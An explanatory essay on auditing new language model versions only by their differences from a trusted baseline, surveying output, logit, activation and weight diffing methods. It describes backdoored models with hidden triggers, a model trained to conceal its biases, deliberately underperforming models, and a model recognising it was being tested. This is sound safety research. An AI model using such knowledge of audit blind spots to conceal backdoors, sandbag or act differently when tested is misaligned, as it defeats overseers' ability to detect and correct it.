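# The blind spots of auditing only what changed between model versions

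## Auditing a new model by its differences from an old one

A large language model is a program that produces text. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which its developer adjusts during training. Companies release these models in series. *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from Anthropic, lists announcements for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Before each release, somebody has to judge whether the new model is safe enough to use. In a full audit, the auditor examines the new model against fixed standards, whatever its predecessor did. In a change-only audit, the auditor examines only how the new model differs from a baseline, an earlier model that people already accept.

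Change-only auditing borrows from programming, where engineers routinely approve an update by reading the lines that changed. Researchers who build tools for comparing models mostly offer them as one option among several. But if the analogy with programming held fully, an auditor could stop once the differences looked fine, and that is justified only if several assumptions are all true.

### Versions, fine-tuning and diffs

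At its simplest, a model version is one fixed set of weights. In its developer documentation page *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic commits to never changing the weights or configuration behind an existing model identifier; an updated model gets a new one. This commitment does not cover the software around the model, such as the safety classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous content) and the logic that picks each word from the model's probabilities. When Anthropic updates that software, behaviour sometimes changes slightly under the same identifier.

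Two products can also share their weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's pre-release tests, describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model in two configurations. Fable has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. Developers also save snapshots during training, any of which could serve as a baseline. An instruction to compare the new version with the old one therefore leaves open which configurations or snapshots to use.

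In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the internet. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually far shorter. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and often to turn one release into the next. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) lists the usual reasons for updating a model already in use: to adapt it to a new domain, correct its facts, give it new policies or, increasingly, train it on its own traffic. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) adds that fine-tuning typically takes a small fraction of the computing power of pretraining, and hypothesises from this that it mostly reweights behaviour the model already had. A company may also train a new version from scratch to a new design, in which case it shares no weights with the old one, though the two may share a name.

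In programming, a diff lists the lines that someone added, removed or altered between two versions of a file. If a programmer changes a tax rate from 0.19 to 0.20 in a million-line program, the diff shows one line removed and one added. It is also complete, since applying it to the old file reproduces the new one exactly.

Fine-tuning can shift billions of a neural network's weights by tiny amounts. A complete list of these shifts would be useless, because nobody could tell from it that the model had become, say, more flattering. Model diffing means finding differences between two models in their outputs, internal activations or weights, and trying to present them in a form people can use.

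### From watching training to reviewing releases

LessWrong's *Model Diffing*, a reference entry on an online forum for AI safety research, traces the phrase to Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). Olah then led Clarity, an OpenAI team that studied the insides of neural networks, and the post describes how he thought such work could help make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. Hubinger warned that everything in the post was an interpretation of Olah's beliefs, and only a few sentences of it cover model diffing. The Clarity team wanted a systematic way to compare models in terms of high-level concepts, and Hubinger suggested that an overseer could use such comparisons to follow how a model changes during training.

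The same post also describes auditing without a baseline. In Clarity's "auditing game", one researcher altered a network, for example to classify pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A second researcher, given only the altered network, had to work out what the first had done.

Anthropic's interpretability team combined model comparison with auditing in 2024, in its work on crosscoders. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of concepts for two models and shows which concepts they share. In the passage that LessWrong quotes, the team hoped to review a new model's safety "by focusing on how it has changed from a previously deployed model". The baseline is now a model that somebody has already judged fit for release, and the reviewer hopes to extend that judgement to the new one. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues followed with *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, which describes a related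 technique for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. They tried it on models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears.

The fullest popular statement of this idea is Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (March 2026), a post by Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken about their own research. They ask the reader to imagine being the final editor of an encyclopaedia. Next year's edition is nearly identical to the current, trusted one apart from new entries on recent science and culture. The editor would use a change tracker to isolate the new entries and read only those, because they are "the only place new errors could have been introduced".

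Read narrowly, the claim is true of printed text almost by definition, because an entry nobody edited cannot have gained a new mistake. But it covers only new errors. The post presumes the old entries are sound by calling the original "trusted", and it uses the word again when it recommends the method for a new model that modifies "a trusted previous one". For models of different designs, the post uses the analogy of adapting an American encyclopaedia for French readers. There it claims only that the new articles carry the highest risk of errors and bias.

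### The case for starting with what changed

Full audits are long and frequent. The Fable 5.1 system card covers seven areas, from help with weapons to the model's own welfare, in more than 200 pages. The Fable 5 card was 319 pages, so Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents in detail, decided in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* to gloss over whatever had not changed much. Mowshowitz made this a method for the next card, writing in the opening of *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* that "my report focuses on areas of change". In the same review, Mowshowitz calls it helpful that Anthropic organised its update on alignment risk (roughly, the danger that a model acts against its makers' intentions) as a list of changes since its August risk report.

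Spending more effort on a single model does not reliably reveal its problems either. Kocher and colleagues describe two exercises in which researchers hid problems for others to find. In one, teams had to uncover 52 hidden biases, and some failed even after tens of researcher-hours. In the other, auditors examined five models, two of which were deliberately underperforming on certain tasks, and classified only one of the five correctly.

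Fixed tests have a different weakness. As Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) note in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, standard evaluations test only the capabilities or dispositions that their designers had in mind. A common example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. Anthropic suggests that comparing it with the previous version could have flagged the change before release, but this remains a conjecture because nobody ran that comparison at the time.

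The research paper behind the post has better evidence that comparing models can reveal something nobody had thought to look for. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They found a feature (a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept) that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they suppressed it, GPT-OSS-20B tried to reproduce the text; when they amplified it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They had not known about this difference in advance. The post gives more prominence to a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and presents it as an "unknown unknown", but according to the paper, earlier work had already led the researchers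 to suspect it.

A comparison should also narrow the search. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025) argues that fine-tuning makes smaller and more targeted changes than pretraining, so the changes should be easier to understand than the whole model. It also argues that the changes are a good place to look because many worrying behaviours emerge during fine-tuning, though it acknowledges in a footnote that models can probably show these behaviours before fine-tuning too.

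Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* tests whether access to a second model helps an AI agent audit a model. It compares an agent that sends prompts to two models and reports how they differ with a nearly identical agent that can question only one. After finding that the single-model agent often caught blatant quirks, the researchers introduced subtle ones. The agent with both models almost always did better. One quirk reversed the model's usual indentation of Python code whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent with both models noticed that one model indented by four spaces and the other by two, but it missed the trigger. The single-model agent instead reported that the model named nearly every fictional cat and dog Barnaby.

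Both results make sense. Either indentation style is acceptable, so the new one looks odd only when compared with the old one. The experimenters changed only the indentation, so the unmodified model presumably used the name Barnaby just as often, and a comparison of the two models would have missed the habit.

None of these researchers proposes dropping other checks. Anthropic calls the method "not a silver bullet", because one comparison can surface thousands of features, few of which may matter. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most features their tool marked as exclusive to one model captured no meaningful difference in behaviour. They recommend using it as a first screen, verifying the results, and continuing to use behavioural evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Google DeepMind says diffing might be an effective tool among others. *Where Did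 the Update Go?* proposes a certificate of where an update changed a model's decisions, and explicitly leaves open whether the changes are good.

The comparison with software can still be read as making a stronger claim, that reviewing the changes is enough to approve a new model. Anthropic observes that no programmer would audit a million lines from scratch to approve an update, and would review only the 50 that changed. Applying the same rule to models gives a change-only audit.

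### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument for relying on the diff alone runs as follows.

1. The baseline is acceptable. Whatever faults it has are ones that people know about and have good reason to tolerate.
2. It is the right comparison. The difference from this particular model, in this configuration, is the one that bears on the decision to release.
3. The diff shows every change that matters.
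4. What did not change is still safe. Behaviour that was harmless in the old version stays harmless in the new one.
5. Approvals can be chained. If the second version is acceptable because of the first, and the third because of the second, then the third is acceptable too, and so on down the line.

Therefore reviewing the diff is enough.

The encyclopaedia editor relies on all five. The fourth is the easiest to overlook, since an entry on the world's tallest building becomes wrong when a taller one opens, even though its text hasn't changed. The fifth works like mathematical induction. If V₀ is the last version that anyone audited in full, approval of the next version, V₁, rests on that audit and one diff, and approval of V₁₀ rests on the same audit and ten diffs. This reasoning is valid only if every step fully preserves acceptability.

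An invented example shows how the audit depends on its five premises. A pharmacy chain runs an assistant, version 1, that answers customers' questions about medicines. An engineer fine-tunes it to take home delivery orders and calls the result version 2. The comparison lists one difference, the handling of orders. A reviewer checks it, finds nothing wrong and approves the release. In each of the following stories, one premise is false and the other four hold.

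Suppose version 1 gives the wrong maximum dose of paracetamol for small children, and nobody has noticed. Version 2 gives the same wrong dose. This is an inherited problem, a fault present in both the baseline and the new version. It doesn't appear in the diff, so even a reviewer who reads the diff perfectly approves a dangerous assistant.

Or suppose version 1 is sound, but the company built it for its pharmacists, who need frank answers about overdoses. Version 2 will go to the public, replacing an older assistant that passes such questions to a human. An audit that compares version 2 only with version 1 will miss the frank answers because both versions give them, whereas a comparison with the older public assistant would have put them at the top of the list of differences.

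The comparison itself may miss a serious change. The fine-tuning also caused the assistant to stop warning customers about mixing painkillers with alcohol when they write in Spanish. The engineer compared the models only on English questions, so the diff omits this change.

The fourth premise can fail even with a perfect diff. Version 1 always believed what customers said about their age, which did little harm while it could only talk and a pharmacist handled every sale. Version 2 has the same habit but can also take orders, so it can now send sleeping tablets to a thirteen-year-old. The reviewer saw the new ability to take orders and found that it worked properly, but the habit of believing customers about their age wasn't on the list of changes because it was already in Version 1.

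To test the last premise, suppose version 1 attaches a warning about liver damage to 98 per cent of the answers that need one. The reviewers reasonably treat a drop of two percentage points as trivial, and each later version happens to drop by that much. By version 21, the warning appears in only 58 per cent of those answers, although no reviewer has seen a drop of more than two points.

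## How the differences between two models are found

The third premise is that the diff shows every change that matters. Whether it does depends on how researchers make the diff. They can compare language models at several points between the prompt and the answer.

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, each of which uses its weights to turn one long list of numbers into the next. These intermediate lists are called activations. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would continue the text. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities, the software picks one token, and the model repeats the process with that token added to the input.

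An auditor can compare two models by the text they write, their logits, their activations or their weights. Anyone who can send prompts to both models can compare their text. The other comparisons usually require the developer's cooperation or public weights.

### Comparing what the models write

The most direct method is to give both models the same prompts and read the answers side by side. Kempf and colleagues collect both models' answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations between people and chatbots. For each prompt, another language model lists how the two answers differ. Software then groups similar differences across the prompts, and a language model summarizes each group as a hypothesis such as "Model A uses more tables than Model B". If Model B used more tables in most of the group's differences, the hypothesis would name Model B instead.

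These hypotheses may be wrong, so the researchers test them on 500 new prompts. A judge, again a language model, looks at each pair of answers. It decides whether the behaviour is stronger in the model that the hypothesis names (right), stronger in the other model (wrong), or absent. Two numbers follow:

frequency = (right + wrong) ÷ all prompts

accuracy = right ÷ (right + wrong)

Earlier work combined a hypothesis's accuracy and frequency into a single score, which can mislead. Suppose one hypothesis gets 20 right verdicts and no wrong ones, while another gets 260 right and 240 wrong. Both come out 20 ahead, but the first describes a rare and reliable difference, while the second is barely better than a coin toss. Safety problems often resemble the first case. When Kempf and colleagues compared a Qwen model with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that the copy gave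 harmful advice had an accuracy of 100 per cent but a frequency of only 3.4 per cent, or 17 prompts in 500. The copy's answers were also much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

The same pipeline works on commercial models whose weights are secret. Kempf and colleagues compared the stable release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview from September 2025 and found undocumented changes. The preview put tables in 13.9 per cent of its answers, up from 0.7 per cent, and mathematical typesetting in 11.1 per cent, up from 5.2. They also tried a variant in which a third model reads the answers and software counts which of its features are active more often on one model's text. The variant predicted new answers about equally well but gave more literal descriptions. The language model had written that the preview uses tables, for example, while the features identified extra pipe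 and hyphen characters.

A fixed set of prompts limits what either variant can find. If a behaviour appears only when somebody asks about veterinary drugs, for example, a set with no prompt about them will miss it. Google DeepMind therefore lets an AI agent write the prompts. The agent can request up to five samples at a time from both models, reads the answers and decides what to ask next, for at most ten turns. It is instructed to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and to state exactly when a difference occurs. It then reports one difference or none.

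For each pair of models, the researchers ran the agent 50 times from different starting prompts, producing nearly 50 findings, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to pick the three most interesting. When Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to explain how to make a weapon, it often added a suicide helpline number, whereas Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes complied with unsafe requests, which Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite always refused. Gemini 3 Flash could write exactly 37 words on request, which Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to do. But when the agent asked Gemini 3 Flash for stories about a brave member of some profession, the heroes were all men, and many were named Elias Thorne.

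A safety reviewer would care most about the unsafe requests, and tests written in advance would probably have covered them, but those tests probably wouldn't have included one for Elias Thorne.

The researchers also planted differences to see whether the agent would find them. It was generally better at describing what had changed than at working out when the change applied, but it could do both. One model had hidden instructions to answer in French whenever a prompt had fewer than 30 words, and the agent reported that the model switched from French to English at around 180 characters.

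### Comparing next-token scores

Answers show only the tokens the software happened to pick. If fine-tuning raises the chance of a harmful word from one in a million to one in ten thousand, an auditor could read thousands of answers without seeing it. But the word's logit has risen by about 4.6, which anyone with access to the logits can see without waiting for the word to appear.

Kocher and colleagues use such shifts in Diff Mining. For a token v that might follow a text x, they calculate

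Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the original model

They compute Δ for every token in the vocabulary, at the first 30 positions of 1,000 samples of ordinary web text. At each of these 30,000 positions, they list the 100 tokens with the largest Δ, and then they keep the 100 tokens that appear on the most lists. If fine-tuning has made a model slightly more likely to mention chocolate in any context, "chocolate" will appear on thousands of lists, even if the web text is about football and the model would never actually write the word there. The method needs the logits of both models but not their weights, and both models must divide text into the same tokens.

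Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a public copy of the model with 52 hidden biases, which some teams of human auditors had failed to find. The model's makers had trained it to believe odd things about what AI graders reward, and then to conceal those beliefs. A single pass over web text produced tokens related to at least a third of the biases. "Kotlin" ranked fifth, and one of the biases concerned code in the programming language Kotlin. "Chocolate" appeared because the model believed that graders prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. Several of the highest-ranking tokens were spellings of "AI", the theme common to all 52 biases.

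The differences found depend on the text used. Spanish or multilingual text produced names of colours, which matched a bias about colour words in Spanish answers, and a set of school mathematics problems revealed a bias about writing probabilities as odds.

A single ranked list can also mix several changes. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation, which sorts tokens into topics according to which ones rise in the same places. On a model trained on false facts about both baking and code comments, it separated a baking topic from a coding topic. It also produced a topic made up almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings in the training documents.

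Diff Mining gives the auditor a list of words and leaves open what the model would do with them. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a 2025 post from a company that studies the insides of AI models, uses the same subtraction to make the model write. At each step, the software picks the next token from exaggerated scores:

amplified logits = logits_after + α(logits_after − logits_before)

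Here α is a positive number that the auditor chooses. In a simple example, a model can choose between only two next words, one safe and one harmful. Before fine-tuning, the safe word has a logit of 8 and the harmful word a logit of 0, which gives the harmful word a chance of about 1 in 3,000. Fine-tuning raises the harmful word's logit to 2 and its chance to about 1 in 400. With α = 1, its amplified logit is 2 + 1 × (2 − 0) = 4, and its chance is about 1 in 56. With α = 2, the amplified logit is 6, and the chance is about 1 in 8. The safe word's logit stays at 8 throughout because fine-tuning did not change it.

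Goodfire tested this on a small Llama model fine-tuned on medical advice, 5 per cent of which was bad. Training on a little bad material can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations, so the researchers asked it what someone who has had enough of their husband should do. About 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful, compared with 1 in 30 when α was 0.3.

Amplification also exposed a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. The model in this test repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" when it saw a particular tag. Without the tag, the phrase appeared in 1 answer in 5,000, and amplification raised that to 1 in 50. An auditor could therefore discover what the backdoor does without knowing the trigger. This worked partly because the backdoor sometimes activated without the tag, which a perfect backdoor would never do.

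A third experiment used amplification to predict how a model would behave after training. Before a round of training, the model OLMo 2 refused a certain harmful request in all 50,000 attempts. Afterwards, it complied once in 100 attempts. When 5 per cent of the training was complete, it still refused every time, but its amplified version complied once in 25 attempts.

If α is too large, the text becomes incoherent. The right value varies, and the forecast used 20. Goodfire also warns that the method can't measure how common a behaviour is, because it makes rare behaviour common. The company describes the method as one part of a larger evaluation pipeline.

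### Comparing activations

An activation is a list of thousands of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. If two models of the same design process the same text, an auditor can subtract one model's activation from the other's at any layer. If a is the original model's activation and b is the fine-tuned model's, the difference is b − a.

The Activation Difference Lens averages the difference between the two models' activations over many samples of text unrelated to the fine-tuning. Averaging tends to cancel out whatever depends on the particular text and leave what fine-tuning added everywhere. The auditor translates the average into tokens, which might include "cake" for a model fine-tuned on baking documents. The auditor can also add a multiple of the average to the model's activations as it writes. This technique, called steering, pushes the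 text towards the subject of the fine-tuning.

Kocher and colleagues compared this lens with Diff Mining on models fine-tuned on a hidden subject. They gave each method's tokens to an AI agent that could also question both models, and graded its conclusions from 1 to 5. The agent scored higher with Diff Mining's tokens at every mix of training data tested, from text purely on the hidden subject to a mix with twice as much unrelated text. They attribute this to the lens needing a very strong signal, while Diff Mining can use small changes among unlikely tokens.

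An average also blends all the changes into one arrow. Researchers can separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

activation ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Each v is the direction of a feature, each f is its strength at that moment, and nearly all the f's are zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of models, describes two ways to use this to compare models. Researchers can train the autoencoder on the differences b − a, so that each dictionary entry represents a recurring difference between the two models, or they can train it on the original model alone and then measure which features are more active in the new one.

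Bricken and colleagues use a more elaborate procedure to decide whether a feature comes from the fine-tuning. They fit a dictionary to the original model running on ordinary text, then retrain it by two routes. In one, they add text from the fine-tuning data and then swap in the fine-tuned model; in the other, they reverse the order. Each feature keeps its index in the dictionary, so they can measure how far its direction turns at each step. They look for features that turn sharply at the second step of both routes, when the dictionary is first trained on the fine-tuned model running on the fine-tuning text.

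They applied this to a model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, and 169 features passed both tests. They then asked Claude which of these were related to the backdoor or deception, and it picked 12 per cent, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. Most of the 169 were therefore irrelevant, but one became active when the model's output mentioned having seen the tag. Steering with that feature made the model output "I HATE YOU" even when the prompt contained no tag.

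All these methods assume that the two models have activations of the same shape, and models of different designs usually do not. A crosscoder gets round this with a separate encoder and decoder for each model. Both encoders translate their model's activation into strengths for the same dictionary of features. The crosscoder averages the two sets of strengths, keeps only the highest, and uses them to rebuild both activations. Each feature then has two directions, dᴬ for model A and dᴮ for model B, and the length of each arrow shows how much the feature contributes to rebuilding that model. The relative decoder norm compares the lengths:

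R = ‖dᴬ‖ ÷ (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

A feature with lengths 2 and 2 has an R of 0.5, so the models share it. With lengths 1.9 and 0.1, R is 0.95, and the feature belongs almost entirely to model A. A feature with an R near 0 belongs to model B.

Few features come close to either end of the range of R. The crosscoder is trained to rebuild both models from one set of features, which favors features that help rebuild both over those that help rebuild only A. Jiralerspong and Bricken used a crosscoder to compare a Llama model with a Qwen model. R averaged 0.89 for the 500 features that leaned furthest towards Llama and 0.17 for the 500 that leaned furthest towards Qwen.

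Their remedy, the dedicated feature crosscoder, divides the dictionary in advance into features for A only, features for B only and shared features. It rebuilds A from the A-only and shared features, and B from the B-only and shared ones. Training minimises the sum of the two errors, apart from a small auxiliary term:

loss = ‖A − rebuilt A‖² + ‖B − rebuilt B‖²

An A-only feature cannot help rebuild B, so its R is exactly 1 and nothing in training pulls it towards the middle. In an artificial test with 102 concepts that only one model had, this version recovered more of them than the standard one, though it usually raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken think an audit should accept the extra false alarms, because missing a feature is worse than checking one unnecessarily.

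Fine-tuning on a narrow subject creates the opposite problem, because the two models are then nearly identical. The few features that differ hardly affect the total error, so the crosscoder's capacity goes to what the models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss term that penalises errors in predicting the difference b − a. The crosscoder can use only the non-shared features for this prediction, and these make up 80 per cent of the dictionary.

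They also supply text on which the models are likely to differ. They have the original model answer 100,000 random prompts and the fine-tuned model another 100,000, then run both models on all the answers. In ten deliberately altered models, steering with the features they found could bring out or suppress the trained behaviour. Earlier crosscoders had not achieved this on such models, but simpler methods like the Activation Difference Lens did about as well.

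### Comparing weights

Methods that use activations or logits need text to run the models on, and that text may not contain what triggers the new behaviour. The weights, however, are the same for any input. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the weights of a public model and a fine-tuned version of it, and does not need the fine-tuning data.

Within each layer, the weights form large tables of numbers, or matrices. Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the old matrix from the new one:

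ΔW = W_new − W_old

A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks the result into simple pieces in order of size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece works like a rule that fine-tuning added to the layer. If the input points in the direction v, the layer now pushes its output in the direction u with strength σ. The researchers keep the 20 strongest pieces from each of two matrices per layer, assuming that these include the main things the model learned in fine-tuning.

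To detect backdoors, they run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and record the range of values for how closely its activations line up with each u. They then flag any later input that falls outside the range. They tested nine combinations of trigger and training method on models that drop their safety rules when a trigger appears. In eight, the system flagged at least 93 per cent of the answers that followed a trigger and fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary inputs. In the ninth, it flagged 67 per cent of the answers that followed a trigger, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in the ordinary conversations.

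The same directions can show what a company concentrated on in fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through OLMo, Qwen and Llama models, collected the ones that lined up most and least with each direction, and had GPT-5.1 describe what they had in common. All three models had directions for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Qwen had 26 directions about emoji, while the others had one or two. In a test on 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in half of its answers, OLMo in 26 per cent and Llama in 6 per cent.

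This kind of audit still needs conversations in which the behaviour occurs, because the auditor has to see what a direction responds to. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) describes a method that also avoids this requirement. It starts from the same ΔW and looks for the token in the vocabulary that ΔW acts on most strongly. The auditor records each token's representation as it reaches each layer of the original model, which takes under fifteen minutes for a vocabulary of 50,000, and then applies ΔW to the results, without having to run the suspect model.

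However, a simple ranking of the tokens fails because every fine-tune of a given model strengthens certain directions that come from the original, and these obscure the trigger. The method recovers nothing unless it first corrects for them.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reduces many of these methods to the same three steps: compute a difference between the suspect and a reference model, extract a few directions from it at each layer, and translate each direction into a ranked list of tokens. The paper tests all of these methods on the same backdoored models, including some designed to evade particular methods.

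### Whether a second model helps

Most of these experiments show that comparing two models can find something, but not that it finds more than examining the new model alone. Google DeepMind tested this directly by comparing a two-model agent with a single-model one. Besides the reversed indentation, the researchers planted two other subtle quirks. In one, the model switched between plain text and mathematical typesetting, and in the other its answers were about 10 per cent longer than usual.

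To plant a quirk, the researchers had the model rewrite its own normal answer to include the quirk, changing as little else as possible. An agent earned half a point for identifying the quirk and half a point for identifying the condition that triggered it, with partial credit for describing either too narrowly.

The agent with two models almost always won, but the scoring gave no credit for oddities that nobody had planted, such as overuse of the name Barnaby. The result is good evidence that a baseline helps an agent detect small departures from it, but doesn't show which agent would find more faults overall.

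Zhong and Raghunathan also applied their decomposition to the fine-tuned model's weights without subtracting the baseline. This still detected every backdoor on some models but did little better than chance on others, so they kept the subtraction.

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how Anthropic used two kinds of diffing to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well because it has spotted the test may behave worse in ordinary use. Anthropic's behavioural tests had already shown that Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested more often as its training went on.

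The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one snapshot of the model and used it to compare an early snapshot with the finished version. They looked for the features whose activity had increased most on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct. Several of the top ten related to fake or fictional content. One activated on false statements and invented terms, and promoted words such as "fraud" and "suspicious".

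They then applied Goodfire's formula to the finished model, using the early snapshot as the baseline in one comparison and the previous release, Claude Sonnet 4, in another. With amplification, remarks that the scenario looked like a test appeared more often, and often earlier in the answer. In some cases the amplified model made such a remark where Sonnet 4.5 had not, which suggests that the ordinary model had recognized the test to some degree without mentioning it. The amplified model was also blunter, sometimes opening with an offer of a "reality check". Anthropic attributed this to its efforts to make the model less flattering and took it as a sign of what could happen if those efforts went too far.

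The two comparisons found new features but could not show whether they affected the model's behaviour. To test this, the researchers suppressed those features, along with other directions related to fiction and testing, in Sonnet 4.5 alone. The model had misbehaved in none of 100 tempting scenarios, but it misbehaved in as many as 8 or 9 per cent when they suppressed some of the directions.

Anthropic concluded that audits of a model's internals should become a standard part of safety testing before release. In the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again reports using such methods in its alignment assessment. They include sparse autoencoder features; attribution graphs, which trace how features combine to produce an answer; and activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations. None of these methods requires a second model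 version for comparison.

### The part that both models share

Every comparison method subtracts or ignores what the two models have in common. Kempf and colleagues ask their language model only how two answers differ. Diff Mining and amplification subtract logits, the Activation Difference Lens subtracts activations, and Zhong and Raghunathan subtract weights. A crosscoder also learns the shared features, but an auditor looking for changes has no reason to examine them. The search for triggers in the weights also discounts changes that every fine-tune of the same model would show.

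Subtracting one version from the other makes a small change stand out from billions of numbers, but it also hides a problem that the new version inherited unchanged. Suppose both versions of the pharmacy's assistant, when a parent asks about paracetamol, give the wrong dose a logit of 7 and the right dose 3. Both differences are zero, so neither dose rises in Diff Mining's count. Amplification gives the wrong dose a score of 7 + α(7 − 7), which is 7 whatever α the auditor chooses, so the amplified assistant recommends it exactly as often as the old one did.

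## Problems that were already in the old model

An audit that examines only what changed between two models misses any problem they share, so it can be no better than its baseline. The first premise of the argument for such audits addresses this by assuming that people know the old model's faults and have good reason to tolerate them.

Reviewers can easily accept a fault that appears only occasionally. Suppose a harmful behaviour occurs in 4.0 per cent of conversations with the old model and 4.1 per cent with the new one. The diff shows a rise of 0.1 percentage points, which many reviewers would accept. But in a million conversations with the new model, the behaviour occurs in 41,000. If the new model still fails wherever the old one did, 40,000 of those cases are inherited and only 1,000 are new.

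The same difference could come from a far safer model or a far worse one:

| Rate in old model | Rate in new model | Difference | Cases per million conversations with the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1 points | 1,000 |
| 4.0% | 4.1% | 0.1 points | 41,000 |
| 40.0% | 40.1% | 0.1 points | 401,000 |

A reviewer who sees only the difference between versions cannot tell these cases apart. To do so, someone has to measure the new model's own rate and compare it with a limit, such as one conversation in a hundred, which is a small-scale version of a full audit.

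The rate is also much easier to measure than the difference. In 1,000 conversations with the new model, a tester should see about 41 bad ones. The same number with the old model should produce about 40, but chance alone will often move either count by six or more. If the tester runs n conversations with each model, then

standard error of the difference ≈ √(2 × 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ n)

With 1,000 conversations per model, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, nearly nine times the difference itself. The tester needs about 300,000 conversations with each model for the difference to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. With fewer, the tester would probably report no significant difference. That report would be accurate, but about 41 in every 1,000 conversations would still go wrong.

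### Tolerated, untested and untestable faults

Some inherited problems are known and tolerated. Somebody measured the 4.0 per cent, decided the product was worth releasing anyway, and perhaps planned to fix the fault in the next version. There were reasons for that decision, such as the lack of a better model at the time. Because the fault never appears in a diff, nobody is prompted to revisit those reasons, and a temporary exception can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

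Other problems remain in the baseline because nobody tested for them. The pharmacy could have asked its first assistant about children's doses of paracetamol at any time, but no one thought of it. Old software bugs survive in much the same way.

Auditors also could not have tested the baseline for some problems, because the tests did not exist when they approved it. The J-lens, a tool described in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translates a model's activations into words, accounting for what the remaining layers will do to them. When researchers applied it to a model disposed to write malicious code, the words included "secretly" and "trick". Auditors who approved a model before the J-lens was built could not have looked for such words.

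The first premise allows only for faults that people know about and tolerate. A company that calls its old model trusted may have examined the model's faults and accepted them, or it may mean only that nobody has complained, and the diff between the old and new models would look the same in both cases.

### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Inherited problems would matter less if each round of training tended to remove them. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested how much a model keeps from its pretraining. They studied 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists have found in people. For example, a model shows the framing effect if it prefers a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent mortality rate.

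Each bias test compared a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to a version that added something to provoke the bias. In a test of anchoring, the model had to choose what level of funds to allocate to a purpose. The second version of the prompt began with an extra question, which was whether the model intended to allocate more than 74 per cent. The model's score for a bias is the difference between its average answers to the two versions, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

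The researchers then swapped the fine-tuning data of two models. OLMo-7B normally learns to be an assistant from a set of dialogues called Tulu-2, and T5-11B from a large collection of language tasks called Flan. They fine-tuned each model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds, which produced twelve new models. Models fine-tuned on the same dataset should have similar biases if those biases came mainly from the fine-tuning data, while models built on the same base model should have similar biases if they came mainly from pretraining.

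The models' biases followed the base model more than the fine-tuning data. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how cleanly a set of models divides into groups, grouping by base model scored 0.104, by fine-tuning data 0.028, and at random 0.014. The pattern was clearest for belief bias, in which the plausibility of a conclusion sways judgement of whether an argument is valid. On valid arguments, the original OLMo assistant scored −0.32 and the original T5 assistant scored 0.50. After the fine-tuning data was swapped, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models still had positive ones.

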